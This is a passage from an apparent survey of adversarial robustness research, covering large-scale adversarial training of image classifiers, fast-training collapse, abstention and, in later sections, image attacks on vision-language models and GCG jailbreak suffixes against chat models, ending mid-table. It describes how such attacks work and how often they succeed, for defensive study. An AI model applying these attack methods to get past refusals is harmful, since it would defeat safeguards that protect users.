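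Lee and Kim tested purification with classifiers of about 37 and 267 million parameters. The larger classifier raised accuracy under l-infinity attacks from 46.8% to 51.1% with DiffPure, but only from 55.8% to 56.9% with their improved purifier. The diffusion model that cleans the images stayed the same, so these figures don't show what a larger purifier would do.

*Generalist++* (2025), a framework for general-purpose robust training, compares a ResNet-18 with a wide ResNet on randomly corrupted CIFAR-100 images. With standard adversarial training, the larger network scored 42.1% and the smaller 41.4%. When training mixed ordinary and l-infinity-attacked images, the larger scored 46.4% and the smaller 42.5%. The benefit of size again depended on the training method. However, random corruptions are much easier to withstand than optimised attacks, so the result may not extend to such attacks.

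Larger experiments are lacking partly because most of these methods search for a new attack on every image at every pass, which takes a lot of computation. *The Power of Many* (2025) tries to avoid this by training an attack generator once, against classifiers with freshly randomised weights, and then reusing it unchanged as data augmentation for any network. That should reduce the computation needed for larger comparisons. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* reviews earlier work and finds that larger models are more robust across a range of budgets, but that the gains are limited and the models require too much computation for practical use.

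## Very large image classifiers trained against one norm

Researchers have tested most defences against unknown attacks only on networks of modest size. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) instead scaled up ordinary adversarial training against a single norm. With a framework called AdvXL, they trained vision transformers with up to about a billion parameters on more than a billion images, using only l-infinity attacks. The largest network set ImageNet records against l-infinity, l2 and l1 attacks. It is hard to say how much the network's size contributed, because the data, the architecture and probably the image resolution changed too.

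### How AdvXL makes large-scale training affordable

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and processes each patch as a token, so smaller images cost less. AdvXL uses this to do most of the training cheaply:

1. In pretraining, it shrinks the images to 112 or 84 pixels a side and attacks them with only one or two gradient steps. The two largest networks see 5.12 billion images this way, about four passes through DataComp-1B, a web collection of some 1.3 billion captioned pictures.
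2. In fine-tuning, the network sees 38.4 million images at 224 pixels, with three-step attacks.
3. The two largest networks get a final stage of 6.4 million images at 336 pixels.

With patches 14 pixels wide, an 84-pixel image has 36 patches and a 224-pixel image has 256. Fewer than 1% of the images that the largest networks are trained on are at the higher resolutions. Wang and colleagues estimate that training at full resolution with strong attacks throughout would have taken about 20 times as much compute.

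Using less compute reduced robustness only slightly in a trial with ViT-B, a transformer of about 87 million parameters, on ImageNet. Training at 224 pixels throughout gave 54.5% accuracy against a 20-step l-infinity attack. Pretraining at 112 pixels took about a quarter of the compute and gave 52.5%. Without the short fine-tuning stage, accuracy was only 39.3%.

Web pictures come with captions instead of class labels. AdvXL therefore borrows a text encoder from CLIP, a type of model that represents pictures and captions as vectors in the same space. The text encoder stays frozen, and only the image encoder learns. For a picture with vector u, its own caption v₁ and the other captions v₂ to vₙ in the batch, the loss is

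−log [ exp(u·v₁/τ) / (exp(u·v₁/τ) + … + exp(u·vₙ/τ)) ]

All the vectors have length 1, and τ is a learned scale. A second term is the same with pictures and captions swapped. This loss replaces L in Mądry and colleagues' min-max objective, and the attack alters only the picture.

Suppose there are only two captions, τ is 0.05, and the picture has a similarity of 0.30 to its own caption and 0.20 to the other. The fraction inside the logarithm is then 88%. If an attack shifts the similarities to 0.24 and 0.26, the fraction drops to 40% and the loss rises from 0.13 to 0.91.

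### Results on three norms

Many of the earlier results on unseen norms came from *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023). The table compares some of that paper's networks with the two largest AdvXL networks, all trained only on l-infinity attacks. The figures are percentages of 5,000 ImageNet images classified correctly under AutoAttack, with budgets of 4/255 for l-infinity, 2 for l2 and 75 for l1. A ConvStem is a small change to a network's first layers.

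| Network | Parameters (millions) | Test image side | No attack | l-infinity | l2 | l1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B + ConvStem | 87 | 224 | 76.3 | 54.7 | 56.3 | 32.1 |
| ConvNeXt-B + ConvStem | 89 | 224 | 75.2 | 56.3 | 49.4 | 23.6 |
| ConvNeXt-L + ConvStem | 198 | 224 | 77.0 | 57.7 | 47.0 | 22.2 |
| ConvNeXt-L + ConvStem | 198 | 320 | 78.2 | 59.4 | 56.2 | 33.8 |
| AdvXL ViT-H/14 | about 630 | probably 336 | 83.9 | 69.8 | 69.8 | 46.0 |
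| AdvXL ViT-g/14 | 1,013 | probably 336 | 83.9 | 71.0 | 70.4 | 46.7 |

Wang and colleagues report beating the previous best results on l-infinity, l2 and l1 by 11.4, 14.2 and 12.9 points. The previous l-infinity best was 59.6%, from the transformer Swin-L, and the other two came from the ConvNeXt-L tested at 320 pixels. Their comparison leaves out the ViT-B with a ConvStem, which had scored very slightly higher on l2 at 224 pixels with less than half the parameters.

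AdvXL is still much less robust to l1 attacks than to attacks in the other two norms, so its union accuracy over all three is at most 46.7%.

The table gives a corrected parameter count for ViT-H/14. Wang and colleagues list 304 million, which is the size of the smaller ViT-L. A standard ViT-H has 32 layers of width 1,280, with about 12 × 1,280² weights in each, or about 630 million in total. Their compute figures also fit the larger number. ViT-g needed 1.6 times as much compute as ViT-H on the same schedule, and its 1,013 million parameters are 1.6 times 630 million.

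### Model size and data in AdvXL

The two AdvXL networks had the same data and training schedule, so they give the cleanest comparison of size at this scale. ViT-g scored higher than ViT-H by 1.2 points on l-infinity, 0.6 on l2 and 0.7 on l1. With 5,000 test images, each score has a sampling error of about 0.7 points, so the gains on the two unseen norms could be due to chance. ViT-g is also only 1.6 times the size of ViT-H, which is too small a difference to show much about scaling.

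Smaller AdvXL runs cover a wider range of model sizes, but Wang and colleagues report only l-infinity results for them, under a 20-step attack. Trained on ImageNet alone, ViT-B scored 52.5%, ViT-L 54.7% and ViT-H 54.9%. Moving from ViT-L to ViT-H doubled the parameters and more than tripled the compute, but raised the score by only 0.2 percentage points.

ViT-L then improved more from new data than ViT-H had from its extra parameters. Adding ImageNet-21K, a collection about ten times as large, raised ViT-L's accuracy from 54.7% to 56.1% with no increase in the number of images seen in training. Training on more of those images raised it to 58.3%. On the same data, ViT-H reached 60.5%, so the larger network had a clear advantage once it had enough data. (The comparison is not perfectly clean, because ViT-H pretrained on smaller images with a two-step attack.)

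The largest gain came from switching ViT-H's pretraining to DataComp-1B and using over six times as many images, which raised its score from 60.5% to 68.2%. Larger models and larger datasets evidently work best together, at least against the training norm. Wang and colleagues report l2 and l1 results only for the two final networks, so their experiments don't show how much the data and the longer training each affect robustness to these unseen attacks.

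### Size and architecture at equal training

Singh and colleagues tested smaller networks on all three norms. The table below covers four architectures at three sizes each. All twelve networks started from weights trained on ordinary ImageNet images and then had 50 passes of l-infinity training with two-step attacks and heavy data augmentation. Each cell lists the accuracies, in per cent, of the small, medium and large versions in that order.

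| Architecture | Parameters (millions) | l-infinity | l2 | l1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 29 / 50 / 89 | 46.5 / 52.3 / 54.3 | 38.1 / 43.8 / 48.5 | 14.9 / 19.5 / 23.7 |
| ConvNeXt + ConvStem | 29 / 50 / 89 | 47.5 / 52.4 / 54.4 | 47.8 / 50.9 / 50.1 | 24.6 / 25.6 / 24.8 |
| ViT | 22 / 39 / 87 | 39.2 / 47.2 / 50.0 | 37.3 / 49.0 / 52.1 | 16.2 / 29.2 / 33.1 |
| ViT + ConvStem | 23 / 40 / 87 | 44.0 / 48.8 / 52.6 | 47.1 / 50.6 / 54.4 | 25.9 / 28.1 / 31.2 |

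Only robustness to the training norm rises with size in every row. From the smallest to the largest ConvNeXt with a ConvStem, accuracy rises by 6.9 points on l-infinity, 2.3 on l2 and 0.2 on l1. In the plain ViT, the gains are 10.8, 14.8 and 16.9 points. Some of the ViT's improvement may come from its starting weights, because the three sizes used different recipes for ordinary pretraining.

The ConvNeXt-L in the earlier table continues this pattern. It has more than twice as many parameters as the ConvNeXt-B and scores 1.4 points higher on l-infinity, but 2.4 points lower on l2 and 1.4 lower on l1. Its training used 128 million images and the ConvNeXt-B's used 320 million, but this difference probably doesn't explain its lower scores on the unseen norms. When Singh and colleagues extended the ConvNeXt-B's training from 50 to 250 passes, its l-infinity accuracy rose from 54.4% to 56.1%, while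 its l2 accuracy fell from 50.1% to 49.1% and its l1 accuracy from 24.8% to 23.3%. The ConvNeXt-L's shorter training might even have helped it on the unseen norms.

The type of architecture also matters more for unseen norms than for the training norm. After 250 passes over the training data with two-step attacks, the ViT-B with a ConvStem scored 1.5 points lower than the matching ConvNeXt-B on l-infinity, but 7.2 points higher on l2 and 8.7 points higher on l1. AdvXL's networks are ViTs, while the previous best model on l2 and l1 in its comparison is a ConvNeXt, so part of AdvXL's lead on those norms may come from the architecture.

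### The convolutional stem

The stem is the part of a network that first turns pixels into features. A standard ViT uses a patch stem, which cuts the image into separate squares of 16 by 16 pixels and converts each square in one step. ConvNeXt does the same with squares of 4 by 4 pixels. A convolutional stem, or ConvStem, instead uses several small, overlapping filters that shrink the image gradually. In the smallest ConvNeXt, a ConvStem increases the number of parameters by 0.1% and the compute by about 3%.

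This small change can matter more for unseen norms than tripling the network's size. In the table above, the smallest ConvNeXt with a ConvStem scores 47.8% on l2, nearly as much as a plain ConvNeXt three times as large (48.5%), although its l-infinity accuracy is 7 points lower. Adding the stem to the smallest ConvNeXt raises its accuracy by 1 point on l-infinity but by about 10 on both l2 and l1.

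Filter size seems to matter. Singh and colleagues tried several two-layer stems for ConvNeXt with first filters of different widths. With a first filter 7 pixels wide, the network's accuracy was 47.6% on l-infinity and 38.8% on l2. With one 3 pixels wide, it was 46.2% and 47.8%. The advantage of the 3-pixel filter over one 5 pixels wide mostly disappeared when both networks had better starting weights. Singh and colleagues do not know why the ConvStem helps so much against unseen norms.

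The training recipe has similar effects. Starting a small ConvNeXt from weights trained on ordinary images instead of random ones raised its accuracy by 4.5 points on l-infinity, 13.5 on l2 and 10.1 on l1. Heavy augmentation then added 4.9 points on l-infinity but lowered accuracy by about 4 points on each of the two norms not used in training. In a network with a ConvStem, it raised accuracy on all three norms by about 5 points, so its effect on the unseen norms depended on the architecture.

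Singh and colleagues tried starting from weights produced by ordinary pretraining on ImageNet-21K, and l-infinity accuracy changed by less than half a point in either direction. ImageNet-21K did help in AdvXL, which used it in the adversarial training itself.

### Image resolution and fixed budgets

The ConvNeXt-L appears twice in the results because Wang and colleagues list it at two test resolutions. The same weights scored 1.7 points higher on l-infinity, 9.2 higher on l2 and 11.6 higher on l1 at 320 pixels than at 224. Most of the improvement on l2 and l1 probably comes from a weaker attack, since larger test images do not make a network that much more robust.

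If the side of an image doubles, each pixel becomes four. Reproducing the same faint pattern on the larger image requires the same change to each pixel, so the pattern's l-infinity norm stays the same, but its l2 norm doubles and its l1 norm quadruples. A fixed l2 or l1 budget therefore allows only a fainter version of the pattern on the larger image.

Going from 224 to 320 pixels per side multiplies the number of pixels by about 2.04. A pattern that used the whole l2 budget of 2 at 224 would need 2.9 at 320, and one that used the whole l1 budget of 75 would need 153. Keeping the budgets at 2 and 75 is therefore like cutting them to 1.4 and 37 at the original resolution.

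When Singh and colleagues tested this on smaller networks by raising the l2 budget in proportion to the image's side length, the gains from higher resolution became marginal. But rescaling does not make the comparison entirely fair, because the larger budget also allows more extreme changes. At 320 pixels, an l2 attacker could turn 8 pixel values from black to white, instead of the 4 allowed by the original budget. Rescaling therefore preserves the strength of attacks made of many faint changes but strengthens those made of a few large ones.

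The test resolution therefore matters for AdvXL's records on the unseen norms. Wang and colleagues' results and the documentation of the public code, UCSC-VLAA's *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, both list the resolution of each training stage but not that of the test. The most likely test resolution is 336 pixels, at which the networks finished training. At that resolution, budgets of 2 and 75 correspond to about 1.3 and 33 at 224 pixels.

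If so, the ConvNeXt-L at 320 pixels was attacked with nearly the same effective budgets, so resolution can explain little of AdvXL's lead over it. The ViT-B with a ConvStem is closer to AdvXL in architecture, but its results are for 224 pixels. AdvXL's ViT-g leads it by 16.3 points on l-infinity, 14.1 on l2 and 14.6 on l1.

If the ViT-B gained as much from larger test images as the ConvNeXt-L did, AdvXL's lead would be about 15 points on l-infinity but only 5 on l2 and 3 on l1. This is a rough estimate, because the two architectures may respond differently to resolution. Still, a thousand times more data and a network over ten times as large may have helped much less against the unseen norms than the headline figures suggest. Testing both networks at the same resolution would settle the question.

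### No control trained on l2

Even if the resolution question were settled, calculating AdvXL's transfer share would require an equally large network trained directly on l2 attacks and another trained on l1. Wang and colleagues trained neither, presumably because each would have cost about as much as the original.

The ViT-g's 83.9% accuracy on ordinary images still gives a rough lower limit on the transfer share, because a network's accuracy under attack cannot exceed its ordinary accuracy. If a network of the same size trained directly against l2 attacks had no better ordinary accuracy, it could score at most 83.9% against those attacks. The transfer share from l-infinity to l2 would then be at least 84% (70.4 / 83.9), assuming that an undefended network scores about zero. The corresponding limit for l1 is 56%.

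The same calculation for the ViT-B with a ConvStem gives at least 74% for l2 and at least 42% for l1. AdvXL's minimums are higher, but its true transfer share may not be, because the smaller network's share could be anywhere from its minimum to 100% or more. The difference in test resolution also affects these figures.

### Scaling studies on CIFAR-10

Two larger sets of experiments measured how robustness grows with scale on CIFAR-10, but only against l-infinity attacks. For *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) trained 320 networks and fitted a curve to the best accuracy at each level of compute. Accuracy grew in proportion to compute raised to the power 0.01. Ten times the compute multiplies accuracy by about 1.023, which would raise 55% to only 56.3%. Adding a million synthetic images to the training set made model size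 matter more and the choice of loss function and weight averaging matter less.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, varied model size and data together. They trained wide ResNets with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million synthetic images and modelled the loss as

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. A, B, α and β are fitted constants. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited model size and data, and it depends on the quality of the synthetic images. With good images, the fit implies that model size and data should increase at about the same rate.

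By this measure, the previous record holder, with 267 million parameters, was too large for its data. A network with 79 million parameters, trained on more images with the same compute, beat it by about 1 point. This agrees with AdvXL's finding that ViT-H gained almost nothing over ViT-L on ImageNet alone. Comparing model sizes on one fixed dataset can therefore understate the benefit of size. This could also apply to unseen norms, but neither CIFAR-10 study tested any.

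Bartoldson and colleagues predict that l-infinity accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90%. One reason is that attacks on a very robust network can change what the picture shows. Their best network misclassified 2,629 of 10,000 attacked images. Three team members and GPT-4 looked at those images, and from their answers the team judged 727 invalid because they no longer clearly showed the original object. They estimate that people would also score only about 90% on the full set. The study is small, but it suggests that a network can stop improving on one norm because the test itself limits accuracy, and that limit may be different for l2 and l1.

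Progress on the standard l-infinity ranking has been slow since then. In April 2026, Bartoldson and colleagues' network was still first on RobustBench for CIFAR-10, with 73.71% robust accuracy. MeanSparse, in second place, modifies that network after training. It scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, but attacks adapted to the modification reduced this to 73.10%, below the first-place network. On CIFAR-100, the leader was a network from 2023 with 42.66%.

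### Adversarially trained vision-language models

In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) extended AdvXL's approach to vision-language models, which take pictures and text as input and answer in words. They trained an image encoder, ΔCLIP, from scratch on attacked pictures from DataComp-1B. Training began with 5.12 billion images at 112 pixels and ended with 128 million at 336 pixels, while the l-infinity budget rose from 4/255 to 8/255.

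Earlier robust encoders, TeCoA and FARE, started from OpenAI's CLIP and were briefly adversarially trained on ImageNet. Against l-infinity attacks with a budget of 4/255, ΔCLIP scored 60.0% on ImageNet without training on its labels, compared with 42.5% for the better TeCoA model. The gap was much larger on photographs of car models, where ΔCLIP scored 88.0% and the best earlier encoder scored 12.7%. But on satellite images, ΔCLIP scored 5.0%, while one FARE model scored 11.1%.

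These results show that robustness carries over to new kinds of pictures, which is different from carrying over to new kinds of attack. ΔCLIP also uses a larger network, higher image resolution and far more training data than the earlier encoders, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of any one of these differences.

Connecting the encoder to LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures, gives a better test of unseen attacks. ΔCLIP was trained against attacks that made it match pictures with the wrong captions. The new attacks use the same norm but are meant to make LLaVA give wrong answers, a goal not seen in ΔCLIP's training. Wang, Xie and colleagues trained a second version of LLaVA, called Δ²LLaVA, directly on attacks against its answers. The table gives accuracy in per cent on VQAv2, a standard set of questions about pictures, and includes the Δ²LLaVA trained with a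 budget of 8/255.

| Model | No attack | l-infinity (4/255) | l-infinity (8/255) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA with ordinary CLIP | 71.5 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| LLaVA with FARE | 66.4 | 30.5 | 20.7 |
| LLaVA with ΔCLIP | 74.8 | 59.6 | 41.1 |
| Δ²LLaVA | 69.5 | 61.0 | 52.4 |

The encoder alone provides about 98% of the protection of the directly trained Δ²LLaVA at 4/255 and 78% at 8/255. Robustness therefore carries over well to an attack with a new goal, but less well when the attack is stronger. Δ²LLaVA also starts from ΔCLIP, so it is not an entirely separate benchmark. When Wang, Xie and colleagues tried the same direct training with an ordinary CLIP encoder, it failed completely.

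They also tested attacks that try to make the model produce an exact sentence, such as false medical advice or an invitation to visit a malicious link. The largest budget was 16/255, twice the largest used in training. Across six target sentences with ten pictures each, the attacks succeeded 100% of the time against the undefended model, 65.0% with FARE, 26.7% with TeCoA and 3.3% against the Δ²LLaVA trained at 8/255.

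The measure counts any failure to produce the target sentence as a success for the defence, even if the answer is irrelevant, so a low attack success rate does not mean that the model still described the pictures well. On two of the target sentences, the attack never made Δ²LLaVA produce the exact words, but the model's captions were less than half as good as under an attack at 4/255. These tests also used only l-infinity attacks, and none measured whether an altered picture could make the model comply with a harmful request.

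*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) tested whether vision-language models become more robust when they use more computation to answer. With FARE's lightly trained encoder, extra computation helped little against strong image attacks until the perturbation budget was reduced to 16/255. At that budget, even models without adversarial training improved. The proposed explanation is that extra computation helps when the contents of an attacked image are still close to the model's training data. Adversarial training could then help indirectly, by bringing more attacked images close enough for extra computation to work. These results concern the strength of the attack, not a change of norm.

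## Attacks stronger than those used in training

An attacker can strengthen an attack used in training by searching harder within the same perturbation budget or by using a larger budget. Searching harder should help little if the training attack already found nearly the worst change allowed, but a larger budget allows changes that training never covered.

### One-step training and its collapse

Running seven steps of PGD on every image makes training several times slower, so researchers have long tried to use only one step. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), introduced by Goodfellow and colleagues, computes the gradient of the loss once and changes every pixel by the maximum allowed amount in the direction that increases the loss.

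In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with several versions of this attack and an l-infinity budget of 8/255. They tested each network with 50 steps of PGD from ten random starting points. The table gives training time and accuracy in per cent.

| Training attack | No attack | 50-step PGD | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step of 8/255 from the original image | 85.2 | 0.0 | 12 |
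| The same, with training stopped early | 71.1 | 38.9 | 8 |
| One step of 8/255 from a random start | 85.3 | 44.0 | 12 |
| One step of 10/255 from a random start | 83.8 | 46.1 | 12 |
| One step of 16/255 from a random start | 86.1 | 0.0 | 12 |
| Seven steps of PGD | 82.5 | 50.7 | 69 |

The two networks that scored zero had resisted PGD fairly well for part of training, then suddenly lost all of that resistance. Wong and colleagues named this catastrophic overfitting.

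*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) reports such a collapse around the 23rd epoch (pass through the data). Accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under the one-step attack used in training rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. A developer who tested only with the training attack would have thought robustness had roughly doubled.

A two-pixel image shows how this can happen. The allowed changes form a square, and FGSM uses the slope of the loss at the centre to choose one corner. If the loss rises evenly across the square, that corner has the highest loss, but if the loss surface bends, another corner may have a much higher one. Training then lowers the loss only at the corner FGSM chooses, and the network can do this by bending the surface so that the slope at the centre points to a corner with low loss. PGD recomputes the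 slope after each step, so it can still find the corner with high loss.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured how unevenly the loss rises around an image by comparing its gradient at the image with its gradient at a random point within the perturbation budget. The cosine of the angle between the two gradients is 1 if the loss rises evenly and about 0 if the gradients point in unrelated directions. The cosine fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch as the network collapsed.

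### Why a random start helps, and for how long

Wong and colleagues thought that a random start helped by training the network on changes of every size up to the budget, whereas plain FGSM changes every pixel value by the full budget. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by training with PGD but enlarging each finished perturbation so that it, too, changed every pixel value by the full budget. Robust accuracy was 50.6%, compared with 50.5% for ordinary PGD training, so the variety was evidently unnecessary.

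Their explanation is that a random start makes the perturbation smaller. Part of the step often overshoots the budget and gets cut off, which leaves an average l2 length equal to moving every pixel by about 7/255. The slope at the original image approximates the loss more accurately over shorter distances. Plain FGSM training without a random start also gave more robustness at the full budget when it used a slightly smaller step. A step of 7/255 gave 45.4% accuracy against PGD at 8/255, almost the same as the 45.6% with a random start, while the full step of 8/255 gave only 36.4%, even with early stopping.

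A random start does not prevent robust accuracy from collapsing, but it lets training handle larger budgets and more epochs first. With the recommended step size, it raised the largest budget that training could handle from 6/255 to 9/255, but robust accuracy was again zero at 10/255. Longer training also leads to collapse. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) found that a random start delayed the collapse from the 20th epoch to the 70th.

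Later fixes improve the search or keep the loss surface close to linear. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's GradAlign penalises the angle between the two gradients. It prevented the collapse even at 32/255, but made training about three times slower than plain FGSM. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) runs PGD for a few batches whenever the collapse begins, and the network then recovers. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization* starts the single step from a perturbation that is already adversarial. *Revisiting and Exploring Efficient Fast Adversarial Training via LAW* (2023) penalises how sharply the network's output can change and averages the network's weights over training.

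### When a weak training attack is enough

Wang and colleagues tested how much robustness AdvXL loses by training with weak attacks, using ViT-B on ImageNet with an attack budget of 4/255. They pretrained the model with one-step attacks and fine-tuned it with one, two or three steps. Accuracy under a 20-step attack was 50.6%, 52.3% and 52.5% respectively, while accuracy on ordinary images was 75.0%, 73.2% and 73.0%. When they instead varied the number of steps in pretraining and fine-tuned with three, accuracy under attack barely changed (52.5%, 52.6% and 52.5%).

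A ViT-B trained only on one-step attacks lost less than 2 points of robust accuracy, whereas a ResNet-18 trained the same way on CIFAR-10 lost all of it. The difference is probably mainly due to the ViT-B's smaller perturbation budget. Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw no collapse on ImageNet at 2/255 or 4/255, even with plain FGSM. On CIFAR-10, all their training methods performed about equally well at budgets up to 6/255. Two-step training, which is safe at moderate budgets, also collapsed at large ones.

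A weak training attack is therefore enough if it finds changes nearly as harmful as those a strong attack would find. Developers can check this with little compute by occasionally running PGD on a small batch and comparing the losses. Before the collapse that Andriushchenko and Flammarion recorded, the average loss under PGD was never more than 5% above the loss under FGSM. In Wong and colleagues' results, seven-step training beat the best one-step training by 4.6 points, although they conclude that defenders don't need strong adversaries during training.

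Network size doesn't seem to be the cause of the collapse. Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced it in a network with a single layer of four filters. One filter had become an edge detector that amplified faint noise, and setting it to zero restored most of the lost alignment between gradients. Wang and colleagues' step-count experiment doesn't show whether larger networks lose less to a harder search, because it covers only ViT-B. Howe and colleagues come closer to testing this in language classifiers, by doubling GCG's search from 64 to 128 iterations.

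### Beyond the training budget

Robust accuracy falls steeply once the attacker exceeds the training budget, but usually not straight to zero. The table combines AutoAttack results from Dai and colleagues with PGD results from Blau, Ganz and colleagues (2022), in *Threat Model-Agnostic Adversarial Defense using Diffusion Models*, all for networks that classify CIFAR-10 images. Each test cell gives the budget followed by the accuracy in per cent, and the last column is the second accuracy divided by the first.

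| Network | Source | Training budget | First test | Second test | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Dai | l-infinity 8/255 | 8/255: 47.5 | 12/255: 28.1 | 59% |
| VGG-16 | Dai | l-infinity 8/255 | 8/255: 44.4 | 12/255: 26.1 | 59% |
| WRN-28-10 | Dai | l-infinity 8/255 | 8/255: 49.9 | 12/255: 28.7 | 58% |
| ResNet-50 | Blau | l-infinity 8/255 | 8/255: 54.2 | 16/255: 19.2 | 35% |
| WRN-34-10, TRADES | Blau | l-infinity 8/255 | 8/255: 55.8 | 16/255: 23.2 | 42% |
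| WRN-28-10, Gowal | Blau | l-infinity 8/255 | 8/255: 66.4 | 16/255: 34.8 | 52% |
| ResNet-50 | Blau | l2 0.5 | 1: 41.6 | 2: 5.7 | 14% |
| WRN-70-16, Gowal | Blau | l2 0.5 | 1: 52.7 | 2: 14.9 | 28% |

TRADES is a variant of adversarial training, and the Gowal networks come from the same group as the large wide ResNets that Croce and Hein fine-tuned. Networks with standard l-infinity training lose about two fifths of their robust accuracy when the attack budget is 1.5 times the training budget, and about two thirds when it is doubled. The l2 networks were already attacked at twice their training budget in the first test, and they kept little robust accuracy at four times their training budget.

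Much of the fall occurs because large budgets are hard even for networks trained on them, not because robustness carries over poorly. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained a ResNet-18 at 16/255 with ten-step PGD, and it scored 30.7% at that budget. The ResNet-50 trained at 8/255 scored 19.2%, a transfer share of about 63% relative to that result. This figure is rough because the two networks and their tests differ, but it is well above the 35% in the table.

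Training at a larger budget, the obvious response to stronger attacks, lowers ordinary accuracy. At large l-infinity budgets, it also reduced robustness to the unforeseen distortions of Kang and colleagues. Training on a broader set of perturbations may be a better option. In Blau and colleagues' tests, a network with Laidlaw and colleagues' perceptual training scored 44.1% at 8/255 and 22.3% at 16/255. At an l2 length of 2, it scored 23.3%, four times as much as the ResNet-50 trained on l2. Variation regularisation also slows the loss of robustness as attacks get stronger. With it, Dai and colleagues' l-infinity-trained ResNet-18 kept 69% of its robust accuracy at 12/255.

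There is little evidence that larger networks keep more of their robustness under stronger attacks. In the cleanest comparison, Dai and colleagues' ResNet-18 and larger WRN-28-10 kept almost exactly the same share of their robustness. Blau and colleagues' WRN-70-16 kept twice the share that their ResNet-50 did, but the two networks also differ in training method. The question is open for the largest networks because Wang and colleagues ran all their l-infinity tests at AdvXL's training budget of 4/255.

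### Letting the network abstain

Ordinary adversarial training teaches a network to give confident, correct answers for all perturbations within a fixed budget. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, suspect that this is why robustness often fails just beyond that budget. A network can't sensibly stay confident in one class indefinitely, because a large enough perturbation can turn the image into a picture of something else. The paper's method instead trains the network to become less confident as the perturbation grows, and rejects any image on which confidence is low.

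Their training target for an attacked image mixes the correct label with an even spread over all K classes:

target = λ × (correct label) + (1 − λ) × (1/K for every class), with λ = (1 − size of change / ε)^ρ

With ten classes and ρ = 10, a change of one tenth of the budget gives λ = 0.35, so the network should give the correct class a probability of about 41%. At half the budget, λ is about 0.001 and the target is spread almost evenly across the classes. Half of each batch is unaltered images with their normal labels, which keeps the network confident on those images. The training attack searches for the change that makes the network most confident in a wrong class, because only a confident mistake would get past the rejection rule.

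Stutz and colleagues trained only on l-infinity attacks, then set the confidence threshold to reject at most 1% of the ordinary images that the network classifies correctly. They report better robustness than standard adversarial training against larger l-infinity changes and against l2, l1 and l0 attacks (l0 counts the altered pixels). Accuracy on ordinary images also fell less.

They also give a simple case in which abstaining removes a conflict between accuracy and robustness. Suppose the data consist of two points, exactly ε apart, with different labels. An attacker can move either point onto the other, so standard adversarial training requires the network to give the same input two different labels. If 30% of the data lie at one point, the best classifier this training can produce is wrong 30% of the time. With the softened target, the network can label both points correctly.

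The method assumes that confidence stays low beyond the perturbation budget used in training. Stutz and colleagues argue that this is safer than extending a confident prediction, because spreading probability evenly across the classes is reasonable for almost any input. They tested the assumption with seven attacks for each norm, adapted to maximise confidence and run for up to 5,000 iterations from up to 50 starts, though it could still fail against a better search.

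The method also assumes that rejecting an image does no harm. That may be true of a login system with a human fallback, but an attacker who only wants to stop a car from reading a road sign succeeds if the network rejects the image. Scores with rejection are also not comparable with ordinary robust accuracy, because a network could avoid all errors under attack by rejecting every attacked image, without classifying any of them correctly.

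### Longer jailbreak suffixes

Chat models can also abstain, by refusing a request. A suffix attack adds a string of tokens to the end of a harmful prompt to try to prevent a refusal. A longer suffix gives the attacker more tokens to choose, so suffix length is like the perturbation budget for images. Generating long suffixes during training takes a lot of compute, but Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025) argue in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* that training on short suffixes can be enough to defend against long ones.

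Their theory concerns a much simpler model, a single attention layer without the usual nonlinearity. Its prompt contains N worked examples, each a point x with d coordinates and a label y = w·x, where the hidden weights w differ from prompt to prompt. The model predicts the label of a new point. The attacker adds M more examples and shifts each added point by up to ε in l2 norm to make the prediction as wrong as possible.

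Fu and colleagues train this model on suffixes of length M_train and attack it with suffixes of length M_test. They prove that its expected squared error is at most

O(d) + O(d²/N) + O(N² × M_test² / M_train⁴)

where O(·) leaves out constant factors. The suffix lengths enter only through the last term, which depends on the ratio √M_test / M_train. If the attacker's suffix becomes four times as long, the defender only has to double the training length to keep the bound where it was. Against a suffix of 120, for instance, the ratio is 2.19 with a training length of 5 and 0.55 with a training length of 20, and the last term is 256 times smaller in the second case. This doesn't mean that √120, or about 11 tokens, would be enough, because the constants are unknown.

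The bound is also loose. In its exact form, it is always more than four times the error of a model that ignores the prompt and answers zero. Part of the robustness comes from predictions being closer to zero. With d = 10, uncorrelated coordinates of variance 1, N = 100 and ε = √10, the formula for the trained weights gives an average prediction of about 75% of the correct value after training on suffixes of length 5, and 26% after training on length 20.

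### Experiments on chat models

The experiments are more persuasive than the theorem. Fu and colleagues trained five chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to refuse harmful requests with GCG suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens. The training data also included ordinary instructions. They tested each model on 100 harmful requests with suffixes of 5 to 120 tokens. The search was also stronger in testing, where GCG ran for 500 iterations instead of 150. An attack counted as a success if a judge model classified any of ten responses as harmful.

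The table gives GCG's success rate in per cent for three of the models, including a larger one that Fu and colleagues added later.

| Model | Training suffix | Test suffix: 5 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | none | 92 | 99 | 96 | 96 | 98 |
| Vicuna-13B | 5 | 11 | 30 | 53 | 67 | 68 |
| Vicuna-13B | 20 | 12 | 11 | 6 | 6 | 7 |
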